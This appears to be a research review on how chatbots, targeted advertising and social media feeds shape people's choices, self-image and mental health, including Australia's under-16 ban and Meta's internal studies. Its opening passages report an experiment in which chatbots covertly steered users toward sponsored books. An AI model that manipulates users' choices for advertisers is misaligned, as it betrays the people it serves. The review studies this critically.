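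Salvi and colleagues suggest that people noticed the label on the book without realizing that the chatbot's arguments were also part of the promotion. A more explicit disclosure might work better. In a UK experiment on policy issues in July 2026, *Toward Meaningful Transparency for AI Chatbots* (2026) found that telling people a chatbot intended to persuade them reduced its influence. People may be warier of a political campaign than of a bookshop, though, so this result may not apply to shopping.

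Before learning which books were sponsored, people in all five groups were about equally likely to keep their book rather than take the dollar. The researchers conclude that the chatbots had genuinely convinced people. However, the test misses many losses. Someone who values her favourite book at $4 and the sponsored one at $2 loses $2 by choosing the sponsored one, but she would keep either rather than take a dollar. Across the groups, only 30% to 39% of people kept their book, which suggests that many did not care much which one they chose. People spending their own money on a laptop or a loan might be harder to steer.

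### Advertising in chatbots today

OpenAI launched advertising in ChatGPT in February 2026, according to The Information's *OpenAI Expands ChatGPT Ads to 26 More Countries*. OpenAI's *ChatGPT Ads expands to 26 new countries* reports that by late October the ads were available in 89 countries and over 100,000 advertisers had used the service. *OpenAI Details How ChatGPT's LLM Ad Stack Selects And Serves Ads* (Osmundson, 2026) reports that a language model uses several messages to work out what a user wants, and an auction decides which ads appear.

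OpenAI says that advertising does not influence ChatGPT's answers and that its safeguards help keep ads out of emotionally vulnerable conversations (*OpenAI Launches Visual Ads in ChatGPT*, 2026). If so, ChatGPT with ads is closer to the neutral chatbot in Salvi and colleagues' experiment than to the persuasive ones. Outsiders cannot easily verify these claims without seeing the system's instructions and records.

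A newer ad format is closer to the persuasive version. In September 2026, OpenAI's *Reimagining advertising with AI* announced a test of "Sponsored Agents", which let users who click on an ad talk to a chatbot sponsored by the business. These users have chosen to talk to a seller, whereas the participants in the experiment had asked for help finding a book. But even when a warning told participants that the chatbot would promote certain books, more than half still chose one of those books.

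Google has also brought ads into AI Mode, its conversational search service. In October it announced ads in ten more countries and, in the United States, alongside follow-up questions, according to *Google AI Mode is getting more ads* (Sood, 2026). Rijo found four sponsored placements in a single answer (*Google AI Mode gains local retailer ads after Search growth slows*, 2026). Google also plans to put ads in its Gemini app and use conversations to identify what people might want to buy, according to *Google prepares to bring ads to the Gemini app* (Adegbola, 2026).

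It is unclear how well ChatGPT ads work. OpenAI cites a partner's finding that WeightWatchers paid 15.3% less for each customer attributed to ChatGPT ads than for each one from paid search. But some of those customers might have signed up anyway, and MediaPost's *ChatGPT Ads Reaches $1B* (2026) reports that advertising agencies had complained of poor results. By the end of August, OpenAI's advertising was bringing in revenue at a rate of $1 billion a year, and OpenAI's *A milestone in expanding access to AI* (2026) says this advertising helps keep a free version available.

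### When a changed choice is a worse one

Nobody can compare 5,495 books, so a system that picks out five good ones saves time and may find something the reader would have missed. Whether a biased recommendation leaves her worse off depends on the alternative. Suppose she would rate the best of the five books 8 out of 10 and the sponsored one 5, and that she would have found a book she rated 6 by searching alone for half an hour. If the chatbot steers her to the sponsored book, she ends up 3 points worse off than with an unbiased chatbot, but only 1 point worse off than with no chatbot, and she saves half an hour.

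The honest chatbot is the fairer comparison when a company could have offered one at the same price. If the service is free only because of advertising, users who could not afford to pay may still gain overall. That argument is stronger for ads shown beside an answer than for advice that advertisers pay to influence, because users can ignore a separate ad and still get the chatbot's best answer.

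A choice is worse if the person would not endorse it after reflection and with accurate information. Changing their mind when they learn of a sponsorship is some evidence of this. In the book experiment, the fall of about 5 percentage points means that about one in seven people who had kept their book no longer wanted it. But some may have given up a book they would have enjoyed because they resented being steered. Others may have kept a poor match because they never learned what the chatbot had left out about the alternatives. To find out, researchers would have to ask people again after they had read the book, and ideally give them one of the other books to compare.

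## Studies of identity and self-image

A recommendation can affect how people see themselves as well as what they choose. Someone who believes that a system picked an item by studying her behaviour can take the item as a judgement about what kind of person she is. Such labels can change behaviour. In a classic study described in The Conversation's *Online ads know who you are but can they change you too*, donors who were called "charitable" were more likely to donate again than donors who were not.

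### Targeted adverts as labels

In *An Audience of One* (2016), Summers, Smith and Reczek found that a targeted advert can work as a label even if its text does not describe the viewer. In one experiment, 188 college students spent ten minutes online and then all saw the same advert for an invented restaurant offering "Refreshingly Sophisticated American Classics". The researchers told some students that the advert targeted them based on their browsing, told others that it targeted them based on age, gender and similar traits, and gave the rest no explanation.

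According to Ohio State University's *Targeted online ads can actually change how you view yourself* (2016), students who thought the advert was based on their browsing were more likely to say that it implied they had sophisticated tastes in food, and more likely to say they would buy a discount coupon for the restaurant. Students who thought it targeted their demographic group were no more interested in the coupon than those who had no explanation. Age and gender are weak indicators of an individual's tastes, whereas browsing is something the person chose to do.

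In another experiment, people who believed their online behaviour had prompted an advert for an environmentally friendly product came to see themselves as "greener". They also became more interested in donating to an environmental charity. Finding the product more attractive would not by itself explain the interest in donating.

The restaurant advert contained no real information about the students, so the explanation alone produced the difference. But labels worked only when they were plausible. Adverts for outdoor products had no effect on people with no interest in outdoor activities. The adverts seem to have strengthened views of themselves that people could already half believe. The students answered soon after seeing the advert, so the experiment does not show whether they felt more sophisticated a week later.

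In *Algorithmic mirrors*, French (2018) randomly assigned 117 women to receive either a stereotypically feminine career recommendation, such as nurse or librarian, or a stereotypically masculine one, such as lawyer or chief executive. She told them that the recommendation was based on their Facebook activity. Women who received a feminine recommendation then rated their leadership ability and self-confidence lower than women who received a masculine one. This comparison cannot show whether the feminine recommendations lowered these ratings or the masculine ones raised them.

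Among women who received a masculine recommendation, those who thought it reflected something about themselves rated their leadership ability higher than those who attributed it to outside causes. This fits the labelling explanation, but women who were already confident may have found the recommendation easier to believe.

Such labels may not reach everyone equally. University of Utah researchers changed one word in an advert, from "responsible" to "irresponsible", and tracked who received each version. The ad system delivered adverts with negative traits more often to women, although nothing about the adverts justified the difference.

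### The feed as a mirror

In interviews, many TikTok users describe the feed as a picture of themselves. Bhandari and Bimo examined the app's design and interviewed 14 people for *Why's Everyone on TikTok Now?* (2022). They argue that TikTok differs from earlier social networks because users mainly encounter versions of their own personas, and they call the result the "algorithmized self".

For *The Algorithmic Crystal*, Lee, Mieczkowski and colleagues (2022) interviewed 24 students in California who actively used TikTok. Most believed the algorithm had learned who they were from their behaviour. One said it showed her "everything from the corners of my mind". Students valued feeds that covered many of their interests and kept up as those interests changed. One had grown tired of Instagram's recommendations because they still reflected an old Disney phase.

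Several students also felt they belonged to a group, even though they rarely spoke to anyone in it. A Mexican student who had struggled to learn Spanish found videos by others who also loved their culture but couldn't speak the language. Others were uncomfortable with what they saw. A few thought the algorithm had correctly identified interests they considered unhealthy, such as snack foods, and wished they were different. Some tried to change what their feeds showed them. One white student began liking videos by Black creators because her feed had shown her mostly white people.

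Lee and colleagues also discuss work by Karizat and colleagues, who found that some TikTok users thought the algorithm sorted people by social identity and suppressed some groups. Karizat and colleagues describe users and the feed as shaping identity together, with users influencing the feed and the feed influencing how they see themselves. *The For You Effect*, a master's thesis based on diaries and interviews with seven young women, also explores how a feed can seem to both reflect and influence its user.

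Teenagers also seem to trust their feeds to reflect who they are. In an interview study of 13- to 17-year-olds, described in The Conversation's *Teens see social media algorithms as accurate reflections of themselves, study finds*, participants tended to dismiss videos that did not fit their self-image as glitches or the result of an accidental click. This makes the feed's apparent accuracy hard to disprove, because only the videos that fit are counted as evidence.

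These interviews are good evidence of what some users believe, but they cannot show that a feed changed anyone. Lee and colleagues recruited people who were already active on TikTok, so they may have missed people who quit because they found its recommendations irrelevant. They also asked participants to describe the algorithm as if it were a person, which may have encouraged them to talk about it as something that knew them.

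### Sexuality, gender and self-diagnosis

Recommendations prompt some people to ask new questions about their identity. In *Recommended Selves*, the philosopher Étienne Brown (2026) recounts how the BBC journalist Ellie House realized she was bisexual after Netflix recommended more and more series with lesbian storylines or bisexual characters. Spotify had also suggested a playlist it described as "sapphic". Research by Simpson and Semaan, cited by Lee and colleagues, found that recommendations could both affirm and violate LGBTQ+ users' sense of who they were.

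Brown thinks recommendations can help people understand themselves, much as a perceptive friend can. The philosopher Casey Doyle objects that people who defer to an algorithm about what they feel or want stop making up their own minds. Brown replies that House treated the algorithm's recommendations as a reason to ask whether she might be bisexual, and answered the question herself rather than deferring to the algorithm.

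In practice, users can't see why they received a recommendation. Brown imagines Farah, a progressive Muslim whose feed fills with posts aimed at conservative Muslim women. Farah concludes that she still behaves like a conservative, so she sees less of her relatives. But the system may have chosen the posts because she lives in a London neighbourhood with many Muslim residents. In that case, she would be trying to overcome a conservatism she doesn't have. Brown therefore wants platforms to explain their recommendations.

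The same difficulty affects people who diagnose themselves from their feeds. Suppose that 50 of 1,000 users have ADHD, and that the system shows many ADHD videos to 60% of them and to 10% of everyone else. It then shows them to 30 people with ADHD and 95 without it, so a user with such a feed has a 24% chance of having ADHD, compared with 5% for users in general. In this invented example, the feed is a good enough reason to seek an assessment, but about three-quarters of the people who took it as a diagnosis would be wrong. If the system also responded to brief curiosity, and so showed the videos to 20% of the people without ADHD, the chance would fall to about 14%, which means that a feed that responds more readily to passing interest can be less reliable evidence about its user.

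Videos about mental health can help people whether or not they have a diagnosis. In *Adolescents' Experiences of Social Media Content Types and Wellbeing*, a 2026 interview study, an 18-year-old said that seeing others with similar struggles had made her feel less alone. Another participant had found self-harm content validating at 13 but later decided it had been harmful. Some participants said self-harm or eating disorder content kept appearing after they had recovered, so feeds may continue to show people content tied to an identity they are trying to leave behind.

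### Body image and social comparison

A feed can affect body image by prompting comparison with other people or by implying something about the user's own body. Dolan (2026), in *Negative feelings about life are more common among teens*, describes a survey in which American teenagers who used TikTok and Instagram reported much more negative comparison than those who used YouTube. Such a survey cannot separate the effect of ranking from differences in what people post on each platform and who uses it. Instagram's internal research on teenagers also examined negative comparison.

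*Adding Insult to Algorithm* (Petro, 2020) tested the effect of an implied judgement. Students sent in their Instagram data, supposedly so that a new system could choose adverts for them. The researchers deleted the data. They then showed students an advert for fitness classes with either a flattering or an unflattering caption, and told some that the system had chosen it for them and others that the system had failed to read their data and picked an advert at random. A control group saw no adverts. Everyone then answered questions about how they felt about their appearance.

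Petro found some support for the idea that an unflattering targeted advert can temporarily change how people see themselves. But students who thought the system had chosen the advert did not find it clearly more personalized than the other students did. They rated its personalization 4.05 on average on a seven-point scale, compared with 3.70 for the others, a difference that chance could explain. Any effect might therefore have come from the caption itself. The final analysis included only 120 of the 298 students who began the study, partly because many declined to send their data.

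Students who believed the system had chosen the advert for them found the flattering one more personal (4.38 versus 3.33), but the difference for the unflattering one was not significant (3.74 versus 4.08). People may accept a flattering label more readily, which would give them some protection from adverts that criticize their bodies. But Petro also describes research by Eslami and colleagues in which many people who saw incorrect interests in their advertising profiles looked for reasons why those interests might be right. Someone who already dislikes her appearance may likewise find an unflattering label plausible.

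### Depressive symptoms and videos about relationships

In 2026, Leung and colleagues went beyond interviews by examining the videos that people's own accounts recommended. Their study, *Neural emotional processing of personally recommended short-video content and depressive symptoms*, appeared in *Computers in Human Behavior*. This description relies on epocrates' summary for doctors, *Content, not screen time, tied to depression* (2026).

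The researchers recruited 60 psychology students, mostly women, with an average age of 20. Each student watched one set of short videos from their own TikTok or Instagram account and another from new accounts with no viewing history. Meanwhile, the researchers used scalp electrodes to compare activity in the left and right frontal regions of the brain, a measure they used as a sign of negative emotional processing. They also rated videos about friendships and romantic partners, which made up about a fifth of the students' recommendations, as positive, neutral or negative.

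Students with more depressive symptoms had fewer positive relationship videos in their feeds, and more negative and neutral ones, even after the researchers accounted for sex and total screen time. Their brain activity showed a more negative pattern while they watched their own recommendations but not videos from new accounts, which suggests that they were not simply reacting negatively to every video. Students as a whole liked their own recommendations more than the videos from new accounts.

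Like the English survey of self-harm content, the study cannot show whether the feed affected mood or the reverse. A break-up could also have caused both the low mood and the interest in sad videos about relationships. Experts quoted in The New York Times' *The breakup loop and why the TikTok algorithm may keep you heartbroken* worry that such videos prolong heartache, but this is their opinion rather than an experimental finding. Leung and colleagues are now collecting data on 13- to 16-year-olds for a possible long-term study, which could help establish the order of events.

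### Does the feed form, reveal or follow an identity?

Suppose a woman begins to describe herself as bisexual after her feed has shown her videos about bisexuality for months. There are three possible explanations, which make different predictions. The feed may have led her to adopt an identity she would not have adopted otherwise. It may have helped her recognize an attraction she already felt but had not named. Or she may have begun to question her sexuality first, and the feed recommended more of these videos because she was watching them.

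| Explanation | What changes first | Effect of randomly adding such videos | Who would be affected |
|---|---|---|---|
| The feed forms an identity | The feed | People describe themselves differently | Even people with no earlier sign of the trait |
| The feed reveals an identity | The feed | People describe themselves differently | Mainly people who already had the trait |
| The feed follows an identity | The person | None | Nobody |

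To investigate whether people's feeds or their self-descriptions change first, researchers could collect the feeds over many months and regularly ask people how they describe themselves. A common cause, such as a break-up, could still explain both changes, and people may change privately long before they tell a researcher. Randomly assigning people to different feeds would solve both problems. To tell whether a feed formed a trait or revealed it, researchers would also have to measure the trait beforehand. A clinician could assess people for ADHD without seeing their feeds, but it would be much harder to measure an attraction that someone has not yet noticed.

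The distinction may not apply to some identities. Brown points out that people form some desires only when a question prompts them to reflect. There may be no fact about whether a student was "sophisticated" before seeing the restaurant advert, in which case the advert could not have revealed it.

Some evidence suggests that feeds adapt to preferences people already have. Hasan, Epping and colleagues (2025), in *One-shot intervention reduces online engagement with distorted content*, observed 838 people on a simulated version of Twitter. Those with more depressive symptoms showed a stronger preference for posts that expressed distorted, overly negative thoughts. A system that learned from their behaviour would probably show them more such posts. However, years of using real feeds may have helped form that preference.

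Alex Russell's *How to Hack Media Choices to Improve Mental Health* (2026) reports that depressed or anxious college students tended to choose media that might improve their mood, while lonely students tended to choose media likely to make them feel worse. These results may differ from those of the previous study because the two covered different kinds of content. People may also deliberately choose a comedy but still pause at a bleak post, and many feeds learn from the pause. A 19-year-old quoted in *Algorithmic recommendation and adolescent mental health* (2026) said that after she hesitated over a few videos that matched her low mood, "it just spirals".

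Two experiments also suggest that content affects people. In *EEG reveals the cognitive impact of polarized content* (2025), a week of negative short videos lowered participants' sentiment scores, while a week of positive ones raised them. *Exposure to Depression Memes on Social Media Increases Depressive Mood* (Akil, Ujhelyi and Logemann, 2022) reports that effect in a small experiment with healthy young adults. Together with Hasan and colleagues' result, these findings make it plausible that low mood attracts negative posts, which then lower mood further. But neither experiment shows that people came to see themselves as depressed.

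The experiments by Summers and colleagues and by French come closest to showing that a recommendation can change how people see themselves. Both tested single messages with invented explanations, and unlike the political experiments on Facebook and X, neither changed a real feed. Harm to identity may have been tested in fewer experiments than harm to beliefs or choices, but confirming this would require a systematic count of the studies. *Digital media engagement and its relationship with depression severity* (2026) calls for more controlled experiments on algorithmic ranking and social comparison.

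Because it would be unethical to fill vulnerable teenagers' feeds with posts about self-harm or extreme dieting, researchers could instead remove such posts from the feeds of a random half of volunteers and ask everyone months later how they saw themselves. As with turning off X's algorithm, finding no difference would not rule out earlier harm, because a teenager who has come to hate her body may still hate it after the posts are gone.

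## Evidence from whole platforms: rollouts, deactivation and age bans

Experiments on individual feeds miss effects that spread from one user to another, so some researchers have studied what happens when a whole platform arrives in a community, or when people leave it. When Facebook reaches a college, for example, students who never join may be left out of parties their friends organize on it. A comparison between colleges would include this harm, but a comparison of users and non-users at one college would miss it because it affects the non-users.

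Studies of platform rollouts, deactivation and age bans can estimate how much harm a platform does overall, but not how much of that harm comes from ranking. In each case, people gain or lose the recommendation system together with profiles, private messages, photographs and an audience of classmates.

### Facebook's arrival at American colleges

Facebook opened at Harvard in February 2004 and spread to other colleges over the next two and a half years, before the general public could join. In *Social Media and Mental Health*, Braghieri, Levy and Makarin combined the dates on which Facebook reached 775 colleges with seventeen rounds of a national survey of student health.

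The researchers compared changes over time at colleges with and without Facebook, because more selective colleges got it earlier and a direct comparison could have been misleading. Suppose the share of students with depression rises from 25% to 28% at a college that has just got Facebook, and from 20% to 21% at one still waiting for it. If both would otherwise have changed by the same amount, Facebook added 2 percentage points. That assumption could fail if students' mental health was already worsening faster at more selective colleges, so the researchers also allowed for different trends and compared students at the same college who had had access for different lengths of time.

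Facebook's arrival worsened an index of mental health by 0.085 standard deviations, about 22% of the effect of losing a job. On a standard depression scale, that is equivalent to 2 more students in every 100 having depression, in addition to the 25 who already had it. The effect was strongest among students whose age, sex and other fixed traits put them at higher risk of mental illness, and it grew with time on the platform.

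Braghieri and colleagues think the harm came from students comparing themselves unfavourably with others. It was greater for students who lived off campus, did not belong to a fraternity or sorority, or came from poorer families, all of whom might feel left out by what they saw. Facebook also changed students' beliefs about how much their classmates drank, but not about how much they used other drugs, which fits what people posted at the time.

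A ranking algorithm is very unlikely to have been responsible, because the site did not yet have a feed of content, as the blog post *thefacebook and mental health trends* (2023) points out. Students compared themselves with others by visiting profiles, so a social network can apparently do some harm without recommending anything. Ranking may since have made such comparisons more frequent or more painful, but this study cannot test that. The researchers also calculate that Facebook accounts for about 24% of the rise in severe depression among college students over two decades. They acknowledge that this figure depends on fairly strong assumptions, and it deserves much less confidence than the main result.

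### Paying people to leave

In a deactivation experiment, researchers pay a random group of users to close their accounts for a while. *The Welfare Effects of Social Media* (Allcott, Gentzkow and two other economists, 2020) reports one with 2,897 Facebook users before the 2018 US midterm elections. People who left for four weeks knew less about the news, but their views on political issues were 0.10 standard deviations less polarized, and their self-reported well-being improved by about 0.09 standard deviations.

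Allcott, Gentzkow and colleagues ran a far larger version with 19,857 Facebook users and 15,585 Instagram users (*The effects of Facebook and Instagram on the 2020 election*, 2024). They offered a random 27% of them $150 to stay off the platform for the six weeks before the election, and the rest $25 to stay off for only the first week. Some people returned early, so the researchers scaled up the results to estimate the effect of staying away completely. The figures below are these estimates, not intention-to-treat effects.

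Leaving Facebook lowered people's knowledge of recent news by 0.098 standard deviations, a little under a fifth of the gap between college graduates and other participants. It also made them less likely to believe three false stories, including one that millions of fraudulent ballots had been cast. Their overall ability to tell true stories from false ones rose by 0.042, but this was not significant after correcting for the number of outcomes tested. Facebook seems to have been a source of both real news and false claims, as the experiment that removed reshared posts also suggested.

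The effects on polarization were small. Affective polarization fell by about 0.03 standard deviations on each platform, which was not significant by the researchers' standard. They could rule out effects on issue polarization larger than 0.04 in either direction, so the 2018 result did not recur. Allcott and colleagues suggest that voters hear so much about politics elsewhere during a presidential election that leaving one platform makes less difference. The two studies also asked about different issues.

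The estimate of 0.03 is close to the 0.027 that Stray and colleagues achieved by re-ranking feeds. The measures differ, but the similarity suggests that a single user might be able to keep their account and still avoid most of whatever polarization the platform adds.

Leaving Facebook reduced people's political activity by 0.167 standard deviations, and leaving Instagram reduced it by 0.090, mostly because they posted less about politics and signed fewer online petitions. Leaving did not change how likely they were to vote.

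All these results are harder to interpret because participants spent some of the freed time on other apps. Increased use of other social media and news apps replaced about 26% of the time they would have spent on Facebook and about 57% of the time they would have spent on Instagram. Someone who switched from Instagram to YouTube, for example, would still be using a recommendation system.

The team reported its results on mood separately, in *The Effect of Deactivating Facebook and Instagram on Users' Emotional State* (2025). An index of happiness, depression and anxiety improved by 0.060 standard deviations among people who deactivated Facebook and by 0.041 among those who deactivated Instagram. The Instagram improvement seemed to come mainly from women under 25, although the researchers had not planned that comparison. Meta also ran its own deactivation study, which became public through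 litigation.

These improvements are probably real but small. Participants knew whether they had quit, and anyone who believes social media is bad for people may expect to feel better without it. Volunteers willing to give up a platform for $150 may also be those who get the least from it. But each person quit while their friends stayed, so they lost contact they might have kept if everyone had left together. Such an experiment could therefore overstate or understate the benefit of a whole community leaving.

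### Australia's ban on accounts for under-16s

Since 10 December 2025, social media companies in Australia have had to take reasonable steps to stop children under 16 from holding accounts. The country's online safety regulator, the eSafety Commissioner, considers that the law covers Facebook, Instagram, Kick, Reddit, Snapchat, Threads, TikTok, Twitch, X and YouTube. Messaging services such as WhatsApp and games such as Roblox are exempt. Parents cannot give permission for an account, but neither they nor their children face any penalty. The law restricts accounts rather than algorithmic feeds, so children may still watch videos without logging in.

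If most teenagers left social media at once, the ban would test what life is like without it when one's friends have also left. Studies that pay people to deactivate their accounts cannot test this. So far, most teenagers have stayed. Companies had removed, deactivated or restricted about 4.7 million accounts by March 2026, according to Social Media Today, but one child can have several accounts and open new ones. The eSafety Commissioner's *Early days, early insights* (2026) followed 803 children aged 10 to 15 from just before the ban until three months after it. The share with an account on a restricted platform fell from 52.4% to 42.1%, while the share who had used such a platform in the past four weeks, with or without an account, fell only from 85.9% to 81.5%.

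Children seldom needed clever workarounds to keep their accounts. The most common reason they gave for still having one was that the platform had not yet asked them to confirm their age (50.2%). Others were that they had listed their age as 16 or over (37.1%) and that the platform had guessed their age wrongly (18.2%).

*Assessing early effects of Australia's Social Media Minimum Age Act* (Barnes, Hall and colleagues, 2026) compared teenagers just below the age limit with those just above it. The two groups should be alike except that the ban applies to only one, so a sudden jump in social media use at 16 would be evidence that the ban works. The study found no clear jump among its 408 participants, but it was designed to detect a difference of 45 percentage points and could easily have missed a smaller one. The method would also miss any effect that spreads to older teenagers, for example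 if a 16-year-old uses Snapchat less because her younger friends have left. However, daily use fell from 78% to 69% among 14- and 15-year-olds and rose from 80% to 89% among those over 16.

Friends may also explain why so few teenagers obey. *Why Bans Fail* (Bursztyn, Duckworth and colleagues, 2026) found that in March and April 2026, 63.8% of 14- and 15-year-olds had used a banned platform in the past week, compared with 87.1% of 16- to 18-year-olds. If the younger group would otherwise have matched the older one, about 27% (1 − 63.8/87.1) were complying. On average, those under the ban said that 68% of their peers would have to stop before they would. In a class of 30, about 20 pupils would have to stop, but only about eight have. Those eight then have a reason to go back, especially since teenagers saw those who complied as less popular.

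The researchers predicted that compliance would fall, and a revised version of their paper, *Understanding the Limits of Social Media Bans* (2026), reports that it dropped to about 5% within two months. This supports their explanation, although weak enforcement could have caused the same decline. Two of the researchers have a financial interest in a company that makes digital wellness tools.

Enforcement has since become stricter. New powers to demand companies' internal documents took effect in September, and the maximum fine is now A$109.2 million, about twice the original. Exactly a year after the ban began, the regulator issued its first fine, A$364,000 against TikTok for allegedly failing to hand over documents, according to AAP's *TikTok first to be fined under social media age ban* (2026). The regulator is still investigating TikTok, Facebook, Instagram, Snapchat and YouTube. The minister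 in charge told Reuters that tougher penalties have forced companies to lock out more teenagers. By December nearly 30% of children had lost an account because of the ban, but AAP also reports that more than four in five under-age users could still get into their accounts.

After three months, most children reported little or no change in their well-being or offline activities. This is almost no evidence about whether social media harms them, because account ownership had fallen by only about 10 percentage points. Even if losing an account improved a child's well-being by 0.1 standard deviations, the average across all children would have risen by 0.01 standard deviations, which is too small for a survey of 803 children to detect. The eSafety Commissioner also says it is too early to judge the policy's intended benefits.

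The survey found some side effects. Children used messaging services and online games more often, and the share of parents unaware that their child had recently used social media rose from 23.3% to 33.3%. Some children may have begun to hide their use, which would make it harder for parents to help when something goes wrong.

The regulator is evaluating the ban with Stanford University's Social Media Lab. It plans surveys at 12 and 24 months, and will also use interviews, smartphone tracking and administrative records. Barnes and colleagues planned a 12-month follow-up for December 2026. Bilston, Brown and colleagues (2026) at the University of New South Wales and the Black Dog Institute describe a separate study that will measure young people's mental health four times (*Tracking mental health and cognitive changes*). If stricter enforcement removes many more accounts, these studies may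 provide evidence about mental health. Otherwise, they will mostly measure the effects of announcing a ban that teenagers ignore.

### The dispute over adolescent mental health

The number of Americans aged 18 to 23 who reported a major depressive episode in the past year rose by 83% between 2008 and 2018, according to survey figures that Braghieri and colleagues cite. The psychologists Jonathan Haidt, author of *The Anxious Generation* (2024), and Jean Twenge argue that smartphones and social media are a major cause of the decline in young people's mental health. The psychologists Candice Odgers, Andrew Przybylski and Amy Orben think the evidence does not support this.

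Researchers disagree about how strongly social media use is linked to adolescents' mental health. In 2019 Orben and Przybylski calculated that digital technology use accounts for at most 0.4% of the variation in adolescents' well-being, a correlation of about 0.06. Twenge and Haidt objected that such figures mix social media with television and games, and girls with boys. They put the correlation between social media use and poor mental health among girls closer to 0.2, which still accounts for only 4% of the variation. Bilston, Brown and colleagues (2026), in *Planned Social Media Ban and Depression and Anxiety in Adolescents*, say that reviews have found only small associations.

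But an effect that explains little of the variation in mental health can still affect many people. If Facebook caused depression in 2 more students out of every 100, it affected 200 people at a college of 10,000, even though an index of mental health moved by less than a tenth of a standard deviation. Much of this part of the dispute is therefore about what counts as a large effect.

A more serious disagreement is about the direction of cause. Reviewing Haidt's book in *Nature* in 2024, Odgers argued that studies following young people over time tend to suggest that those who already have problems use social media more, or use it differently. The commentary *Debate* adds that most studies survey people only once and ask how long they spend online rather than what they do there. Haidt relies more on experiments and on studies like the Facebook rollout, which are good evidence that the link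 is not entirely due to unhappy people seeking out social media. However, these studies mostly involve college students and adults, and the rollout predated TikTok and Instagram, so they make harm to 13-year-olds plausible but don't show how large it is.

Haidt also argues that the harm is collective. A girl who quits alone may be lonelier because her friends still meet online, so comparisons between individuals could miss the benefit of everyone quitting. Bursztyn and colleagues report that Australian teenagers who complied with the ban found it harder to keep up with friends and felt more bored, although they also felt less pressure to check their phones. This fits Haidt's argument, but it also fits the simpler view that social media is useful to teenagers, and only a ban that most teenagers obeyed could distinguish between the two explanations.

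Researchers agree more widely that some young people are at greater risk than others. Orben and colleagues (2022) found that heavier social media use predicted lower life satisfaction a year later for girls aged about 11 to 13 and boys aged about 14 to 15. *Adolescent Mental Health in the Age of Social Media* (Lim, Cheng and Lim, 2026), a research review for clinicians, concludes that risk depends more on a young person's vulnerability and on harmful content than on hours of use. The Facebook rollout also did the most harm to students who were already at risk.

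The two sides draw different conclusions from this. If harm falls mainly on a minority, a ban takes something useful from the majority, and it might be better to change what feeds show or to help the children most at risk. But if the harm comes from a whole age group moving its social life online, helping individual children would not be enough. The evidence so far supports a small average harm from social media, with larger harm for some people. It does not establish that social media caused most of the decline in young people's mental health, and it reveals very little about how much recommendation systems contribute.

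### Public concern

Even so, the public has become more worried about social media. *Concerns about social media's negative impact are growing* (Hutchinson, 2026) summarizes a Pew Research Center survey of 37 countries, published in autumn 2026. Opinions of social media's effect on democracy have worsened since Pew's previous survey in 2022. In the United States, 64% of adults say social media is bad for democracy, and people in richer countries are generally more negative.

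A survey like this is direct evidence of what people think, which matters to governments considering a ban, but only weak evidence of how social media affects a democracy. Respondents cannot observe how their country would have fared without social media, and many of their opinions must come from news coverage of the same dispute. Self-reports are more useful for things people can observe in themselves, such as how often they open an app, if they answer honestly. Bursztyn and colleagues checked teenagers' honesty with a method that hides each person's answer but still reveals the overall share. They estimated that 64.5% used banned platforms, close to the 63.8% who had admitted it directly.

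## Company documents and court cases

Platform companies can link their own experiments to survey answers and advertising revenue, which outsiders cannot do. Some of this research, mostly Meta's, has become public. In 2021 Frances Haugen, a former Facebook employee, gave journalists and regulators thousands of pages of internal documents, and lawsuits have since forced companies to hand over more. The material that emerges this way tends to be damaging, because whistleblowers copy what worries them and lawyers quote what helps their clients. Companies also select what helps their own case when they reply, so outsiders do not know how many internal studies found no harm.

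A Meta test called Project Daisy shows how conclusions can depend on which documents someone reads. According to *Youth Online Harms and Project Daisy* (2023), the company tried hiding the number of likes on a post from everyone except the person who posted it. Engagement and revenue fell, and likes became less important to teenagers. The Wall Street Journal reported in 2021 that employees had also told Mark Zuckerberg, the chief executive, that the test did not change overall measures of well-being. Someone who read only the 2023 account might conclude that Meta had found a remedy and rejected it to protect revenue.

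### Facebook's 2018 ranking change

In January 2018 Facebook announced that its feed would favour "meaningful social interactions", such as conversations between friends, over passive reading and watching. Mark Zuckerberg presented the change as good for users' well-being. Internal documents that the Wall Street Journal published in 2021 show that the company also made the change because people had been commenting, liking and resharing less, and staff worried that they might eventually stop using Facebook.

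The new formula gave one point for a like, five for an emoji reaction or a simple reshare, and 30 for a substantial comment, whether the comment congratulated the post's author or insulted them. It also adjusted the points for how close the person responding was to the author.

Facebook's data scientists later wrote that the change had "unhealthy side effects" on political posts and news, and that false, toxic and violent material was especially common among reshares. Political parties in Europe told the company that they had become more negative in response to the change. One Polish party's social media team estimated that the negative share of its posts had risen from half to 80%. Clementson describes this effect on posters, but the figure is only one party's estimate, and politicians have a reason to blame an algorithm for their tone.

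The company's later tests are better evidence. The formula had also rewarded posts predicted to set off long chains of comments and reshares. Facebook reduced this reward for political and health posts in 2020, after tests showed that doing so limited the spread of false content. The Washington Post reported that when Facebook cut the weight of the "angry" reaction to zero later that year, users saw less misinformation and graphic violence but were just as active. These results don't show whether users' beliefs changed as a result of what they saw.

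Facebook replied that a ranking change was not the source of the world's divisions, which had been growing for decades in some countries. That is a fair response to people who blame the 2018 formula for polarization in general, but it does not address the narrower criticism from Facebook's own staff that the formula had made public debate on the site worse.

### Instagram's research on teenage girls

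The Journal also published an internal slide from 2019 that read, "We make body image issues worse for one in three teen girls." The reports led state attorneys general to investigate and eventually sue Meta, according to *Meta reaches $17 billion settlement with states in landmark trial* (Ortutay, 2026).

Facebook objected that the figure covered only girls who had already said they had problems with body image. If half of all girls had such problems, one in three of them would be one in six of all girls. The company also said that some of the research relied on only 40 teenagers. One survey covered 12 problems, including loneliness and anxiety. On all of them except body image, girls who struggled with the problem were more likely to say that Instagram helped than that it made things worse.

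Interviews with 40 people can reveal a problem but not how common it is. Larger surveys avoid that weakness, but they still rely on girls to judge what caused their own feelings. A girl who reports that she felt worse after looking at Instagram cannot know how she would have felt if she had never used it, or if only her feed had been different. The same doubt applies to the favourable answers that Facebook cited.

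Other internal studies measured how often young users had harmful experiences, which people can report more reliably than the causes of their feelings. Arturo Béjar, a former Meta engineering director, testified in August 2026 that these studies had found much higher rates than Meta acknowledged publicly (Ruwitch, 2026, *Meta, states agree to $17 billion settlement in child safety trial*).

### Project Mercury

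In 2020 Meta worked with the ratings company Nielsen on a study, code-named Project Mercury, in which people stopped using Facebook for a week. The study became widely known in November 2025 through *Plaintiffs’ Omnibus Opposition to Defendants’ Motions for Summary Judgment* (2025), a brief by school districts suing several social media companies. People who stopped reported less depression, anxiety, loneliness and social comparison, according to the passage Fast Company quotes. Meta ended the project and did not publish the results.

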